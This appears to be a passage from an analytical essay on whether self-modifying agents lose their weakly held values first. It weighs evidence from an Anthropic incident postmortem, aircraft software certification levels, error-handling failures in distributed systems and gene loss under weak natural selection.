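A fault that affects few cases can be just as hard to see. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that from August 5, 2025, a routing error sent 0.8 percent of requests for one model to the wrong servers. A routine change on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour. Users reported a decline from this and two other faults, but the company's tests did not capture it, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

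Even if every misrouted request had failed, the average score would at first have dropped by no more than 0.8 points. By the formula for total scores given earlier, detecting that drop clearly on a pass-or-fail test with a standard deviation of 0.5 would take about 35,000 trials. Those trials would also have to pass through the faulty routing. Anthropic has since decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

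Companies write post-mortems about losses that users notice. If an update destroyed a property that hardly anyone cares about, few users would complain, and the developer might never find out. So these records probably leave out many of the losses that the argument predicts, and they can't show how often any kind of property fails.

### Aircraft software

Aviation grades its checks by importance more explicitly than AI companies do. Engineers first decide how serious the effects would be if a piece of software failed. They then give it a level under DO-178C, the guidelines for software on aircraft, and the level determines how many objectives the developers must meet. The objectives cover matters such as reviewing requirements and testing code. Rapita Systems, which sells software-verification tools, lists these counts:

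| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

The levels rest on a rule similar to the one from the model of separate checks. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains that regulations require more severe failures to be less likely. As a guide, a catastrophic failure should happen at most about once in a billion flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million and a major one once in 100,000.

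The number of objectives also rises much more slowly than the required safety, as checking effort did in the model. Level A has only 15 percent more objectives than Level C, but its allowed failure rate is 10,000 times lower. The comparison is loose because some objectives take far more work than others. Level E software resembles a value below the no-checking threshold, except that its failure does no harm. Level D software is closer to a weak value, since its failure matters a little and it has about a third as many objectives as Level A.

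Nobody outside the industry seems to know whether Level D software fails more often. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, found no public evidence of the defect rate at any level under the previous version of the guidelines. But he cited a report by Andy German on software for the C-130J, a military transport aircraft, in which Level A and Level B code had about the same rate of anomalies.

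Daniels (2019) had little faith in that result. In *Thorough Test Suite?*, a message to a mailing list, he recalls leading one of the teams that examined the code. Most of it had not yet been through the verification that the guidelines require, and the anomalies ranged from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes. Better data on Levels A and B might still have been of little use, because the version of the guidelines then in force had 66 objectives for Level A and 65 for Level B, although Level A's extra testing requirement is demanding. Comparing Levels A and D would be far more informative. Daniels proposed having teams verify the same open-source program to different levels and count the defects they found, but he had no results to report.

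The overall safety record doesn't settle the question either. More than 22,000 certified jets were in service by 2014, and Daniels notes that nobody had blamed software failure for the loss of an airliner in passenger service, though the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which flight-control software played a part, came later. But if engineers have assigned the levels correctly, Level D software cannot bring down an aircraft however often it fails. Its failures would be small nuisances for the crew, which a record of crashes would not include.

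These checks mostly miss errors in the requirements themselves. In most of the computer-related incidents in one collection that Daniels cites, the software did exactly what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe in circumstances nobody had foreseen. Checking the code against the requirements more thoroughly would not have helped. Such errors limit what grading can achieve, as the undetectable errors do in the earlier model.

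Rushby also asks, more basically, why the extra objectives should make failures rarer when they are all about whether the code is correct. He favors other researchers' answer, that extra evidence raises the probability that the software is perfect, meaning it will never cause a safety failure however long it flies. The copying program discussed earlier is similar because it either has a flaw or doesn't.

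### Code that developers thought unimportant

Grading by importance works only if people judge importance correctly. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined 198 failures in five widely used systems that store or process data across many computers. They classed 48 as catastrophic because all or most users lost their normal access or their data. In 92 percent of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected a survivable error and then handled it wrongly, compared with 25 percent of the other failures.

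Many of the mistakes were simple. Yuan and colleagues estimate that basic tests of the error-handling code would have exposed the fault in 58 percent of the catastrophic cases. In one system, a developer had left a "TODO" note in place of the code to handle a rare error, and the error eventually took down a cluster of 4,000 computers.

Yuan and colleagues give several reasons for the neglect. Developers may not have considered these errors critical, or may have believed they would rarely occur. One developer wrote in the code that a certain error would never happen, although a number that grew too large could trigger it. Handling errors properly is also difficult, and new features tend to take priority when a deadline is near. When the researchers ran their program for finding badly written error handlers on its own code, it found five empty ones.

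The developers seem to have focused on what they thought mattered, as a rational agent would. They misjudged the importance of code that rarely runs but that everything depends on when it does. An agent could make the same mistake about one of its values. If S = 10⁹, k = 1 and q = 0.01, as before, and a value has a weight of 0.1 but the agent believes the weight is 10⁻⁸, the agent doesn't check that value at all. It saves about 14 units of effort but takes on an expected loss of a million units. If the agent had judged a weak value's weight correctly, the expected loss from that value would be at most about 1 unit per rewrite.

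The argument for selective loss assumes that an agent knows how strongly it holds each value. If it doesn't, it will first lose the values it believes to be weak, and some of these may be among its strongest. An agent is most likely to mistake a strong value for a weak one when that value seldom affects what it does, as with a strong wish to prevent nuclear accidents.

The 92 percent figure doesn't show that error handlers fail more often than other code, though, because the study left out all the errors that the software handled correctly, as Yuan and colleagues point out. Engineers also design these systems to survive the failure of any one part, so a fault that brings down the whole system has usually got past the error handling already. Yuan and colleagues cite an older study of an IBM operating system in which faulty error recovery caused 21 percent of all failures and 36 percent of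 those with a high impact. Its share was again larger among the serious failures, but by much less.

Differences among the systems give mixed support to the idea that careful error handling prevents disasters. Cassandra had the lowest rate of faulty handlers, and only 2 of its 40 sampled failures were catastrophic. But 21 of HBase's 41 sampled failures were catastrophic, compared with 9 of 41 for HDFS, even though the researchers' program found a lower rate of faulty handlers in HBase.

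### Genes under weak selection

A species can lose a useful gene. The loss begins as a mutation in one individual and may spread through the population by *genetic drift*, the effect of chance on how many offspring each individual leaves. (This is different from the drift in an agent's values described earlier.) Natural selection works against the spread if individuals without the gene tend to leave fewer offspring. The selection coefficient, s, measures that disadvantage, so an s of 0.001 means 0.1 percent fewer offspring on average.

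According to the *nearly neutral theory* of evolution, selection has almost no effect on a mutation if its selection coefficient s is smaller than roughly 1/Nₑ. Nₑ is the *effective population size*, the size of an idealized population in which chance would have the same influence. *The Case for Junk DNA* notes that it is typically much lower than the actual number of individuals. For species such as humans, with two copies of most genes, biologists often put the threshold at 1/(2Nₑ). *Copy-number changes in evolution* applies that threshold to deleted stretches of DNA. Chance determines whether a deletion spreads or disappears if its s is far below the threshold, and selection does if its s is far above.

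A standard formula from the geneticist Motoo Kimura shows how sharp the change is. In a species with one copy of each gene, a population loses a gene with benefit s at about

x/(eˣ − 1), where x = 2·Nₑ·s,

times the rate at which it would lose a useless gene. Suppose that Nₑ is 10,000, which puts the threshold at 10⁻⁴, and that mutations destroy any given gene in one birth out of a million:

| Benefit of the gene (s) | Rate of loss, compared with a useless gene | Average time until loss, in generations |
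|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 million |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.90 | 1.1 million |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.31 | 3.2 million |
| 10⁻³ | 1 in 24 million | 24 trillion |

A gene with a benefit of 10⁻⁵ is barely safer than one with no benefit. But in a population with an Nₑ of a million, it would be as safe as the gene in the last row.

This cut-off is much sharper than the one for an agent that checks its values separately. For that agent, a tenfold rise in a value's weight lowers the risk of loss tenfold. Here, a tenfold rise in benefit from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ lowers the rate of loss by a factor of more than 7 million. *Survival of the simplest in microbial evolution* derives a similar pattern from a different model, in which the rate of loss falls exponentially with the strength of selection on a gene. The threshold in that model rises with the size of the genome, so a microbe with more genes is more likely to lose the ones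 that are only slightly beneficial.

The evidence from bacteria fits the theory fairly well. *Bacterial intra-species gene loss occurs in a largely clocklike manner* found that bacteria mostly lose genes that were already less conserved and less constrained, which suggests that selection on them was weak before the loss. This is partly circular, because a gene that bacteria lose easily will be missing from many related strains and so will look poorly conserved. Constraint, which concerns how freely a gene's sequence changes, is better evidence. The losses also accumulated at a fairly steady rate, as they would if they did not depend on environmental changes.

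Natural selection favors some gene losses. The gene *ompT* is common in the bacterium *E. coli*, but close relatives in the genus *Shigella* have lost it. The gene interfered with their ability to cause disease, so losing it was an advantage. *Selection-Driven Gene Loss in Bacteria* suggests that such cases may be fairly common. Large deletions increased growth at 3 of 11 random positions on a bacterial chromosome, and the researchers calculated that bacteria with such a deletion could take over a population in fewer than 1,000 generations. The closest parallel among AIs is competition that favors those without a certain value, rather than an error that nobody caught.

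Of the three kinds of record, genomes give the clearest evidence that important parts last longer. But step 3 isn't involved, because nothing in a genome divides up checking effort. Selection acts only after a mutation has destroyed a gene, when individuals that still have the gene leave more offspring. This requires a population in which some members have kept the gene. An agent that replaces itself with a single successor has no such population, so it must find the error before the switch or rely on a backup. Its no-checking threshold also depends on how much effort checking takes, whereas a gene's threshold depends on how strongly chance affects the population.

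Importance also means something different for genes and for values. Selection preserves a gene only to the extent that the gene helps its carriers reproduce. A terminal value can have a large weight without helping the agent survive. Selection among agents would not protect such a value, though the agent itself would check it carefully. An agent can also plan ahead and guard a value that will not affect any of its decisions for a thousand years, while a gene that is useless for that long can survive only by luck.
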